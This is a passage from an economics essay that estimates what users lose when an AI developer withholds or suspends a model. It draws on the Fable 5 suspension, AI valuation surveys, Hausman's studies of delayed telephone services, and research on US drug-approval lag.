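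Some of the checks suggest that the benefit may be larger. When Hua counted all of the developers' pull requests and weighted each developer equally, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3.6 points, with an interval of +0.1 to +7.1. This was the only significant result among many checks on the suspension, so it may be due to chance. Alternatively, the typical developer may have gained more than the very busy ones who dominate the main average.

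The merge rate doesn't measure time saved. If a developer finishes the same five changes by three o'clock instead of six, they save three hours, but the merge rate stays the same. Hua argues that measuring this would require a randomised trial, and notes that people in such trials often don't use the tool they are given.

Hua thinks the effect was small most likely because developers give AI mostly simple, clearly described tasks that the older model could already do. This fits what Mowshowitz wrote when Fable 5 came out, that it helped most with work that earlier models weren't worth using for. A count of routine changes would largely miss the people doing that kind of work.

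### Losing every chatbot or only the best one

The Italian ban and the Fable 5 suspension left users with different alternatives. Most Italians who lost ChatGPT had no other chatbot, since Google's Bard did not reach the European Union until July 2023. They went back to search engines, colleagues and, if they paid for it, Copilot. Fable 5's customers went back to Opus 4.8, which was nearly as good in general use. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored only 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8 on an overall index of AI ability, in a test where Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.

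When a developer withholds a new model today, users usually keep the old ones, so their loss is closer to that of Fable 5's customers. Suppose an older chatbot is worth $30 a month to someone compared with having none, and a new model is worth $32. If the new model is held back, that person loses $2 a month in value, so an estimate based on a ban on all chatbots would be far too high.

Even a small loss per user can add up across many users. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If Fable 5 was worth $1 a month more than Opus 4.8 to 100 million of them, the 19 days without it cost them about $62 million in total. No study of 297 developers could detect a benefit that small per person, so Hua's result does not show that the total loss was negligible.

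The gap also depends on the task. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute for everyday programming, but some abilities are nearly absent from the older model. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit, while Mythos Preview often did. A security team without access to Mythos Preview had no comparable substitute.

### Losing a familiar tool

People who lose a tool they rely on are worse off than people who never had it, at least for a while. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. They worked more slowly and often misjudged how long a task would take. Some accepted lower standards or put work off until the study ended. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment,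 because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

Losing access also had some benefits. Participants felt that the work was more their own, and two who asked other people for help found them more useful than the models. Oh and colleagues chose people who depended heavily on AI, so the diaries cannot show how large the disruption would be for an average user. They do show that it came from having arranged working days around a tool that answered at once, whereas someone who has never used it has deadlines and habits that already fit the tools they have.

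Skills can fade as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found growths that could become cancerous in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the fall.

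Suppose the fall in the doctors' unaided detection rate, from 28.4% to 22.4% of examinations, was real, and that the same doctors found growths in 34% of examinations with AI. Switching the AI off would then lower their detection rate by 11.6 percentage points. If they had never had the AI, they would have missed a gain of only 5.6 points. A researcher who used the effect of switching it off to estimate the benefit lost by withholding it would overstate that loss by a factor of about two.

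The losses measured during an interruption can also be smaller than the losses from withholding a model. People need time to discover what a new model is good for, and a long delay takes that time away. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although this result is only marginally significant. If it is right, some of the loss would appear months later, as projects those developers could not take on.

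Fable 5's users had too little time with it in June to forget how to work without it. Hua's estimate is therefore fairly close to what programmers lose in the first weeks when a developer holds back a somewhat better model. It is a poor estimate of what they lose in a six-month delay, because with six months of access they might have learned to hand over work that they still do themselves.

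## Putting a money value on a product people do not yet have

Researchers can study an interruption only after people have had a model and lost it. A developer deciding whether to hold a model back needs an estimate earlier, preferably in money, to compare the loss to users with the harm it hopes to prevent. Economists have faced this problem with other new products, including telephone services that US regulators kept off the market for years.

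### Why revenue is a poor guide

Suppose five people would pay different amounts for a month of a chatbot that costs $20:

| Person | Most they would pay | Surplus at $20 | Surplus if it is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | $80 | $100 |
| Ben | $50 | $30 | $50 |
| Chloe | $30 | $10 | $30 |
| Dev | $15 | Does not buy | $15 |
| Eve | $5 | Does not buy | $5 |
| Total | | $120 | $200 |

At $20, three people buy. The developer receives $60, and the buyers gain a consumer surplus of $120. If the developer gives the chatbot away, it earns nothing and the surplus rises to $200. A demand curve plots the same information, showing how many people would buy at each price. Consumer surplus is the area under the curve and above the price.

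A developer can't charge every customer the most they would pay, and competition pushes prices down further. The Yale economist Nordhaus concluded that most of the gains from new technology go to consumers. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his estimate that innovators in American businesses outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the total surplus since the Second World War. They captured about 7% at first, but that share then declined.

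A delay that costs a developer $10 million in profit does not necessarily cost society about $450 million, as Nordhaus's share would imply. That share is an average over half a century of innovations, many of which had no close substitute, whereas people waiting for a withheld model can often switch to a rival's.

### Paying people to give up AI for a month

Most people use AI for free, so economists can't infer its value from sales. They can instead ask people how much money they would want to go without it. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored this approach for digital goods.

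In August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson applied it to generative AI in a *Wall Street Journal* column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from these tools in 2024, while four large suppliers earned roughly $7 billion from them in the United States.

Collis has published the figures behind that estimate. The last column below shows how much each stretch of the demand curve adds to the average value per user, assuming that straight lines join the points and that everyone would keep AI if offered no money to give it up.

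| Monthly payment offered | Users who would rather keep AI | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.80 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.10 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.90 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.80 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.60 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.60 |

The column adds up to $98, the average Collis used. He multiplied it by 82.3 million users and 12 months to get $97 billion. Half of the $98 comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the researchers had answers only at the two ends. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority who are very attached to AI. About half of all users would have accepted $3 to give up every AI tool for a month.

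Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) give the fuller account in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, in samples matched to the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next morning, in return for a sum of money. In the 2026 survey, the sum was picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

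They then fitted a curve to the answers:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here p is the payment, and the data determine α and β. The median value, the payment that half of users would accept, is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area, up to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each payment.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
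| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The mean for July 2025 is $98, the same figure Collis used for 2024. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the team found a median of $0.52, so the $97 billion estimate may be too high for that year.

In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen keeps the estimate up to date. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion a year, but only because more people were using AI. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

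### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, so people may have answered carelessly, though it is not clear that this inflates the result. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports that experiments with real consequences often produce higher values, and gives a median of $38 a month for Facebook. The $500 limit also lowers the mean for AI, since 12% of people in the March survey refused $500. A month is also a short period, and someone who would go without AI for March in return for $100 might want far more than $1,200 to go without it for a year.

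A more basic difficulty is that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. One reason is that they can only pay what they have. A student with $40 to spare can't pay $200 for a month of AI, but can refuse an offer of $200 to go without it for a month. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The gap between what people demand and what they would pay is widest when nothing else does the same job, because the money they receive can't buy a replacement.

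Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much money people would accept to give up the tools, because their respondents already had them. People waiting for a withheld model do not have it yet, so what they would pay for it is arguably the better measure, and it would usually be lower. But it also has a serious flaw, because it gives more weight to people with more money. A patient living on disability benefits might be willing to pay only $20 a month for a copy of their old voice but refuse $1,000 to give it up. A developer that surveys its users should ask both questions and report both answers.

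When people say how much they would need to be paid to give up a product, they allow for the money they would save by no longer paying for it, as Nguyen explains. If a subscriber who pays $20 a month would accept $30 a month to stop, the service is worth $50 a month to them in total and their surplus is $30.

### The telephone services that US regulators delayed

The closest precedent for valuing a withheld technology is Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). Hausman used the kind of demand curves that the economist Sam Peltzman had applied to drugs to estimate the value of two services delayed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephones and broadcasting.

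The first service was voice messaging, voicemail that runs on the telephone company's equipment instead of an answering machine at home. AT&T asked to offer it in 1981. The FCC refused to let the company run it as part of its ordinary network, and the court that broke up AT&T then barred its local successors from offering it at all. The successors launched it in 1990, which Hausman estimates was five to seven years late.

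Hausman reasoned that nobody can buy a product that is not on sale, however much they would pay. A ban therefore has the same effect as a price so high that demand falls to zero, which he calls the virtual price. NBER's *New Products and Price Indices*, his own short summary, describes regulators as implicitly setting the price at that level. His calculation for voice messaging had five steps:

1. He collected prices and subscriber numbers from 18 states for 1991 to 1994, after the launch. Prices ran from $2.80 to $11 a month.
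2. He estimated how demand responds to price. High demand in a state can itself push the price up, so he used prices in other states to pick out differences due to cost. A price 1% higher reduced subscriptions by about 1.6%.
3. He found the virtual price. If demand falls in a straight line from the average price of $8, it reaches zero at 8 + 8/1.61, or about $13.
4. He measured the area between the two prices. Subscribers' gains range from zero to $5 a month, so the average is $2.50. For 16 million subscribers, that comes to about $480 million a year.
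5. He applied the result to the years of delay, with adjustments for how price and demand might have differed.

The straight line gives Hausman's lowest estimate because it assumes that no customer would pay more than $13. A curved line, which allows for some people valuing the service much more, gives $1.27 billion a year. Hausman also tried a virtual price of $25 a month, roughly what a small business would pay for a second telephone line to avoid missing calls, and got $2.1 billion.

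Mobile telephones were a far bigger case. Hausman thought the technology was ready by the early 1970s, but service did not begin in the United States until late 1983. He estimated demand using data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993, then asked what Americans would have gained in 1983 if mobile telephones had already been on sale for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
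|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and half the demand | $16.7 billion |

He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. In 1991, Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had estimated that the ten-year delay cost $86 billion, or about 2% of US output in 1983, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000). Their report, as quoted in Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, found that systems "could have been operational in 1973" if the FCC had gone straight from its 1970 decision to issuing licences. Two FCC staff members, Kwerel and Williams, cited the cost estimate in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* when they argued for giving companies tradable rights to radio frequencies.

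### Objections to the telephone estimates

The figures are very imprecise. The standard error on the $49.8 billion estimate is $22.6 billion, so a 95% interval would run from about $5 billion to $94 billion. The shape of the demand curve matters even more. Demand for mobile telephones fell by only about 0.5% for each 1% rise in price. If that held at every price, the surplus would have no upper limit, so Hausman had to cut the curve off at the price people were paying in 1985.

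The economist Ariel Pakes, whose comments appear with Hausman's paper, pointed out that the calculation depends on prices that have never been charged. An economist can estimate how a 5% price rise would affect sales while staying close to the data, but measuring the whole surplus requires guessing how people would behave at prices many times higher. Pakes was more convinced by the simple lower estimates than by the statistics. He found it hard to believe that the keenest user of voice messaging would not have paid another $5 for it.

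Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist at the FCC, doubted that an earlier launch would have produced the same market. In the mid-1970s the FCC planned to license one mobile operator in each area, but by the 1980s it had decided on two, so the delay may have spared customers a monopoly. Handsets cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so it seems optimistic to assume a price only 50% higher in the earlier period. Similarly, if an AI developer would have charged three times as much for a model in April as it did in June, it should use the April price to calculate what users lost in between.

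Rosston also suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission for voice messaging as a way to press the telephone companies to open their networks to competitors. Hausman replied that this made consumers "the ultimate pawns". The FCC's official worry was that AT&T would subsidise voice messaging by overcharging for local calls. Hausman had estimated that harm at less than $100,000, against a gain of more than $1 billion, and wrote that the FCC never compared the two. He did the fourth step of the four-step test for the regulator, though his estimate of the harm left out other reasons the FCC may have had for withholding permission.

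These estimates can also come from people with an interest in the result. Hausman had testified for the local telephone companies in a related FCC case. *Economic Impact of Delaying the Deployment of Auction 108 2.5 GHz Licenses* (2023), which the consultancy Brattle prepared for T-Mobile, estimated that radio frequencies T-Mobile had bought but not yet received would generate about $28 billion in consumer welfare. An AI developer would have a similar interest in a high estimate if it wanted to release a model, and in a low one if it had already decided to wait.

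### Valuing a product before its launch

Hausman's method is especially useful for AI because demand for a new product already reflects the available alternatives. People deciding whether to pay for voice messaging, for example, could have bought an answering machine instead. A demand curve for a new model therefore directly gives v − v0 in the loss formula from the first section, as long as the older models stay on sale at the same price.

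But Hausman needed several years of sales data, and a developer has none for a model it has not released. Pakes suggested estimating what customers will pay for each feature of the products already on sale, then adding up the values of the new product's features. A developer could look at how much more its customers pay for a model that is faster or makes fewer mistakes. This works for improvements to features that earlier models had, but not for a new ability, such as writing working exploits for Firefox, because nobody has ever chosen whether to pay for it.

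The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, used a cruder method in 2000 for third-generation (3G) mobile service. It took an estimate of what consumers gained from all existing mobile services, $53 billion to $111 billion a year, and expected the benefits of 3G to be about as large. That was a fair guess at the size of the market, but it overstated the loss from delay, because people waiting for 3G still had ordinary mobile phones and would have lost only the additional value of 3G over those phones.

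### Turning a trial result into a value per user

A randomised trial can measure the difference between a new model and the old one before a general release. The developer gives the new model to a random half of a group of volunteers, and the other half keep the old one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several studies that found AI improved the speed or quality of work in particular jobs. The developer still has to convert results measured in minutes or mistakes into money, and each step of that conversion needs an assumption.

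Suppose 1,000 office workers get access to a new model and another 1,000 keep its predecessor. The first group finishes the same weekly work 18 minutes sooner on average. Only 60% of that group use the new model, so if the others gain nothing, each user saves an average of 18/0.6, or 30 minutes a week. At $40 an hour, that time is worth $20 a week, or about $87 a month. If the new model costs $20 a month more than the old one, the net gain per user, v − v0, is about $67 a month.

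The $40 is the weakest part of this calculation because it is only right if the worker or the employer uses the half hour for something worth as much as paid work. The benefit may also go to someone other than the worker. Workers gain if they go home earlier, the employer gains if it gives them more to do, and customers gain if competition makes the employer pass the savings on in lower prices.

In medicine, the person who benefits is usually not the user. Suppose doctors reach the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 difficult cases with the old model and in 82 with the new one. If one in 20 of the extra correct diagnoses saves a patient a year of healthy life, and a year is worth $100,000, the new model is worth 0.02 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $100 per case. The trial provides only the first of these numbers. To estimate the second, researchers have to follow patients for months or years. If the true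 figure is one in 200 rather than one in 20, the value drops to $10 per case.

In both examples the comparison group keeps the older model. A comparison with people who have no AI would measure the value of AI in general rather than the value the new model adds.

### From all AI to one better model

The figure of $172 billion a year, or about $14 billion a month, also covers all AI tools, so it is far more than Americans would lose if one developer held back one model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more than people who used one. The researchers suggest the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

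The change between surveys roughly indicates how much value better models add. From July 2025 to March 2026, the average monthly value rose by $26.50. If improved models caused all of that rise, each month of progress across the industry added about $3.30, and a model four months ahead of the best alternative would be worth about $13 a month more to an average user. These estimates are probably too high, because people also found new uses for the tools they had. Between March and July 2026 the average fell slightly, even though Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so the same calculation shows no gain for that period. This is consistent with Hua, who found no clear gain from Fable 5 in programmers' merged work, although sampling error could easily explain such a small fall.

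A developer could get a better answer by running the choice experiment on the new model itself. It could give a random sample of customers the model for a month, then offer each of them between $1 and perhaps $100 to go back to the old one for the next month. It would have to pay those who accepted and switch them back. The customers' choices would give v − v0 for ordinary users, and a trial with several thousand people would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most. A small trial carries some of the risk that made the developer hesitate, but far less than a general release, and the developer can choose people it knows and watch how they use the model.

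Even a well-designed experiment would miss some benefits:

| Method | What it values | Gains to people who do not use the model | Uses found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published choice experiments | All AI tools together | Left out | Appear only when researchers repeat the survey |
| Demand curve after launch | The new product beyond its alternatives | Left out | Included if customers had found them by the time of the data |
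| Randomised trial | The new model beyond whatever the other group uses | Included if researchers measure them, as with patients | Mostly left out |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out harm to others and changes in the rate of scientific discovery, so their estimates could be too high or too low overall.

A product's later use can be much larger than forecast. In 1980 the consultancy McKinsey forecast for AT&T that Americans would have 900,000 mobile telephones by 2000. According to Reason, the real number was more than 109 million. A regulator who had used that forecast for N would have underestimated the number of people affected by a factor of about 120. A developer that had surveyed users in December 2024, when the median value of AI was $0.52 a month, would have missed most of the value that the same kind of survey found 15 months later.

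Delay can also discourage companies from inventing new products. *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (2002) examines a period when the FCC regulated new services more lightly. Telephone companies created 60% to 99% more services than the study's model predicts they would have created under the stricter rules. Hausman's method cannot value services that nobody created, because they have no price and no customers. The AI equivalent would be products that start-ups never build because they do not know when they will get access to the model they need.

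## Drug lag: how the cost of late approval was measured

Hausman's telephone estimates drew on older work about medicines. In the 1970s, doctors and economists tried to measure what American patients lost when a new law slowed drug approval. They disagreed for years about the size and cause of the loss.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in several thousand European babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she judged it poorly tested, so few American babies were harmed. Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that American doctors still received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken the tablets.

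Until 1962, the FDA judged only whether a drug was safe. If it did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug, according to Henninger's *Drug Lag*. In 1962 Congress ended this automatic approval and required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug works. Companies also needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people.

Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the new requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. The drug worked as a sedative, so proving that it worked would not have revealed the danger to unborn children.

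The law made approval much more demanding. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new product in 1958 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine ten years later. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, put the FDA's average approval time at seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. American companies introduced 233 new drugs between 1957 and 1961, and 76 between 1967 and 1971.

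Stricter rules can hurt patients by delaying a useful drug or by leading a company to decide that it is too expensive to develop. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, looked for drugs that other countries already had. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, tried to count the drugs that nobody had developed.

### Comparing Britain with the United States

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the drugs that reached the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Britain had similar standards of medical care but less strict drug rules. A British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs from 1963, but companies did not formally have to prove that the drugs worked until 1971.

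Wardell chose nine areas of medicine, including heart disease, asthma, infections and cancer. He counted each new chemical substance once, however many brands or combinations contained it. He left out vaccines, new salts of existing drugs, and any drug that either country had before 1959. He took the launch dates from commercial drug indexes, then asked 50 companies to check them and supply what was missing.

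This left 180 drugs. By the end of 1971, both countries had 82 of them and only one country had the other 98.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drugs that arrived here first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Total lead, in drug-years | 120 | 59 |
| Drugs available only here | 77 | 21 |
| Time available only here, in drug-years | 256 | 68 |

(The other 14 shared drugs arrived in both countries in the same year.)

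A drug-year is one year in which one country has a drug and the other does not. Britain had about twice as many drug-years as the United States for drugs that both countries had by the end of the study period, and nearly four times as many for drugs that only one country had. The second comparison leaves out any waiting after the period ended. For example, cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks, counts as exclusive to Britain from 1968 because it did not reach American patients until 1973.

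Drug-years don't measure how much patients needed the drugs. The gap was widest in heart, lung and digestive medicine. Six cancer drugs were available only in Britain and four only in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna found none of them outstandingly good or bad.

Wardell therefore asked specialists at British teaching hospitals what would happen to their patients if certain drugs disappeared and the doctors had to use something else. This is close to asking for v − v0 in the loss formula.

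| Drug that Britain had | Condition | Patients who would be no worse off | Predicted effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol and orciprenaline | Asthma | A third | 19% of all patients would have a worse prognosis |
| Beta-blockers | Angina | Fewer than a third | Two-thirds would have worse control of their angina |
| Carbenoxolone | Stomach ulcer | Fewer than a third | A fifth would need surgery |
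| Co-trimoxazole | Kidney infection | More than half | 11% would need to go to hospital |

These are doctors' impressions, and the doctors may have overrated drugs they had chosen themselves. They also tended to save beta-blockers for angina patients whom an older drug, nitroglycerin, had failed to help. Those patients would lose more than average without beta-blockers, so it would be wrong to apply the two-thirds figure to everyone with angina.

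American doctors knew little about the drugs they were missing. In a survey at Rochester, the average doctor had heard of 1.6 of the 12 drugs on Wardell's list.

### From late drugs to lives lost

Wardell and Lasagna estimated the deaths caused by one delay in approving a safer kind of sleeping pill. Britain approved nitrazepam, a benzodiazepine, about five years before the United States approved any benzodiazepine for sleep. Older sleeping pills, especially barbiturates, were much more dangerous in an overdose.

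The United States recorded 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills over two years in the late 1960s, which comes to more than 3,700 over five years. In New Zealand, where officials had encouraged doctors to switch to nitrazepam, it made up a third of all sleeping-pill use by 1971. Wardell and Lasagna inferred that early approval and strong official support could have prevented a third of the American deaths, or about 1,200 over five years.

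The calculation is easy to follow, but its last step is weak. People at risk of an overdose may have been less willing than others to change pills, so replacing a third of the pills would not necessarily prevent a third of the deaths. The calculation also counts the effect of an official campaign as a benefit of early approval. However, the records missed many deaths, so the starting figure was too low.

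Peltzman estimated that a two-year delay in the first three effective tuberculosis drugs would have caused 13,000 more deaths and cost $2 billion. Studies of this kind valued illness and death by lost earnings and the cost of treatment, which gives little weight to the lives of retired people.

Gieringer (1985), who favoured letting informed patients choose their own drugs, used a more general rule in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. He assumed that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a one-year delay leads to 1,000 deaths. He then estimated how much drugs had contributed to the fall in deaths from the main diseases they had made less deadly. For 1960 to 1977, his estimates added up to a reduction in the yearly death rate of 33 to 68 per 100,000 people.

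If all of that improvement had come one year later, a country of about 200 million people would have had roughly 66,000 to 136,000 more deaths over the period. The range is wide because Gieringer relied on mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts. The estimate is for a one-year delay of every useful drug, which is more than anyone had shown the 1962 law to cause.

### Predicting the drugs that never appeared

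A comparison with Britain can't reveal a drug that no country has. Peltzman's study, published in 1973, instead compared the United States before and after the law. Seidman and Grabowski and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated how the number of new drugs responded to earlier demand for medical care, such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors.
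2. He used this relationship to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. He treated the difference between the prediction and the actual number as the law's effect.
3. He estimated demand curves for new drugs from their prices and their shares of the market for each kind of treatment. These gave the consumer surplus from new drugs before and after the law, and so the value of what was missing.
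4. He looked for the waste that the law was supposed to prevent. If false claims had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned better. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference.
5. He added the cost of higher prices, because companies with older drugs faced fewer new competitors.

| Effect of the law | Peltzman's estimate per year |
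|---|---|
| Less spending on drugs that don't work | $100 million gained |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | $300 million to $400 million lost |
| Weaker competition | $50 million lost |
| Net effect | $250 million to $350 million lost |

The net loss was about 6% of all spending on drugs.

Peltzman handled safety separately and with less confidence, because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent. According to Gieringer, Peltzman roughly estimated that delays to especially effective drugs lost a further $200 million a year, against less than $50 million gained from fewer injuries. Peltzman thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

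The study had a hostile reception in Congress. At a hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly told Peltzman to name one important drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that much of his estimate concerned drugs nobody had developed, which he therefore could not name. An FDA official objected that he could not put a price on a human life or on a child's missing limbs. The FDA still told the hearing, without measuring the benefits or risks of its system, that the benefits outweighed the risks.

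Peltzman's calculation has more serious problems than these. Sales are an uncertain guide to health, as Gieringer points out, since worthless patent medicines once sold very well. In the second step, Peltzman also attributes everything that reduced the number of new drugs after 1962 to the law. But thalidomide itself had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the same hearings that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", companies would have tested fewer risky drugs.

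### How much of the decline the law caused

New drugs became rarer in other countries too. Gieringer cites a 1978 article by Donald Kennedy, then head of the FDA, for this point, and adds that the American decline began some months before the law took effect. Another FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, had argued that drug research was maturing. Companies already sold many similar drugs for the common conditions, and the remaining diseases were harder to understand.

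Grabowski and colleagues tested this by comparing the United States with Britain. If ideas were running out, or thalidomide had made companies cautious, British research should have suffered as well. They counted only drugs discovered in each country, because many of the drugs launched in Britain came from American laboratories and the American law might have held those back. They then divided each count by what that country's industry had spent on research about five years earlier.

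| New drugs per $1 million of research | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | Sixfold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | Threefold |

(Spending is in 1963 dollars.)

This comparison is difference-in-differences applied to ratios. If American productivity had fallen only by the same proportion as British productivity, American companies would have produced about 0.082 drugs per $1 million in the late 1960s, about twice what they actually produced. In a fuller statistical analysis, the law raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

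Grabowski and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that would make the law's effect look small. They attributed the whole British decline to causes other than the law, although Britain had introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. However, they had only two years of British data from before the law, so the comparison could have been distorted if those years were unusually good or bad.

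On their result, the law did reduce the number of new drugs, but Peltzman was probably wrong to blame it for the whole decline. It's hard to learn more from American data alone. The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the law's effect from that of a shortage of ideas, but his measure of the shortage no longer had a significant effect when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data.

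Some delays also came from the way officials applied the law. FDA staff told Seidman that one person who distrusted drug companies had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. After a change of management, approvals resumed under the same law. An estimate of what patients lost by waiting can include those years, but it should not attribute all of that loss to the 1962 law.

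### Whether the missing drugs mattered

At the 1973 hearings, the FDA objected to Peltzman's measure, claiming that important drugs had kept arriving at about the same rate for 22 years and that only minor ones had become rarer. If so, patients had lost much less than the totals suggest.

Peltzman replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list did show a significant decline. Market shares are also evidence against the FDA's argument. The 233 drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 took 20% of the market, or about 0.09% each. The 76 introduced from 1967 to 1971 took 5.5%, or about 0.07% each. If the law had removed only drugs that few doctors wanted, the average share of the remaining drugs should have risen.

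This evidence is limited because a drug for a rare disease can be vital to a few patients and still sell very little, and because advertising also affects sales.

In 1973 the FDA testified that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. A year later Richard Crout, who ran its drugs bureau, told senators that he would modify that statement and that some drugs sold abroad offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety and convenience.

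Important drugs may be delayed less than others. Companies have more reason to hurry with a drug that will sell well, and the FDA may give it priority. Dranove and Meltzer (1994), in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, found that the average time from a drug's first patent application anywhere to FDA approval had risen from 3.5 years to 13.5 since the 1962 law. But the more important drugs got through development and approval faster, so they concluded that earlier work had probably overstated the harm from the lag.

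A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose one drug saves 910 lives a year and arrives one year late, while nine others save 10 lives a year each and arrive three years late. The average delay is 2.8 years and the ten drugs save 1,000 lives a year, so multiplying the two gives 2,800 deaths. Adding up the deaths for each drug separately gives 910 + 270, or 1,180.

Delays also differed between kinds of treatment. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, reports that Britain was ahead by 5.1 years for respiratory drugs but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections. Some valuable drugs still arrived very late. Wardell's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* reports that the United States was the 51st country to approve rifampin for tuberculosis and the 106th to approve co-trimoxazole. Dranove and Meltzer's finding is therefore a reason to estimate the loss drug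 by drug, but it does not show that the loss was small.

### When a lag protects patients

Practolol became the best-known example used to argue for delay. Like other beta-blockers, it reduces the effect of adrenaline on the heart. It was available in Britain from 1970 and was useful for some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not safely take propranolol, the only beta-blocker then on sale in the United States. When Senator Nelson challenged Peltzman, practolol was one of the two drugs he mentioned.

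Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' skin and eyes and the tissue at the back of the abdomen, and the manufacturer stopped promoting it. Americans escaped most of this harm because the FDA had not approved the drug, although some had taken it in trials.

Wardell still thought the lag had done more harm than good. In 1979 he estimated that practolol, if doctors used it optimally, would save at least 10,000 American heart patients a year, and that its side effects would be "small, controllable, and highly acceptable" by comparison. Doctors would not use it optimally, so 10,000 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The figure also depends on which alternative practolol is compared with. By June 1975 other countries had nearly a dozen newer beta-blockers. If one of them could have prevented the same deaths without the injuries, the loss came from not having that drug, and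 the FDA was right to keep practolol out.

An estimate of the benefits of delay should cover all the harmful drugs, not only practolol. Wardell discussed withdrawn drugs separately but left them out of his main count, which made Britain's lead look better than it was. One of these drugs was benziodarone, an angina drug that its manufacturer withdrew after 11 reports of jaundice.

To see how much harm new drugs did overall, Wardell and Lasagna used reports from New Zealand, which introduced drugs in much the same pattern as Britain. Over four years, doctors there reported 93 deaths that might have been due to a medicine. A new drug was the only plausible cause in just 6.5% of them, or about six. Older drugs caused most of the harm, and delaying new drugs cannot protect anyone from those already on sale.

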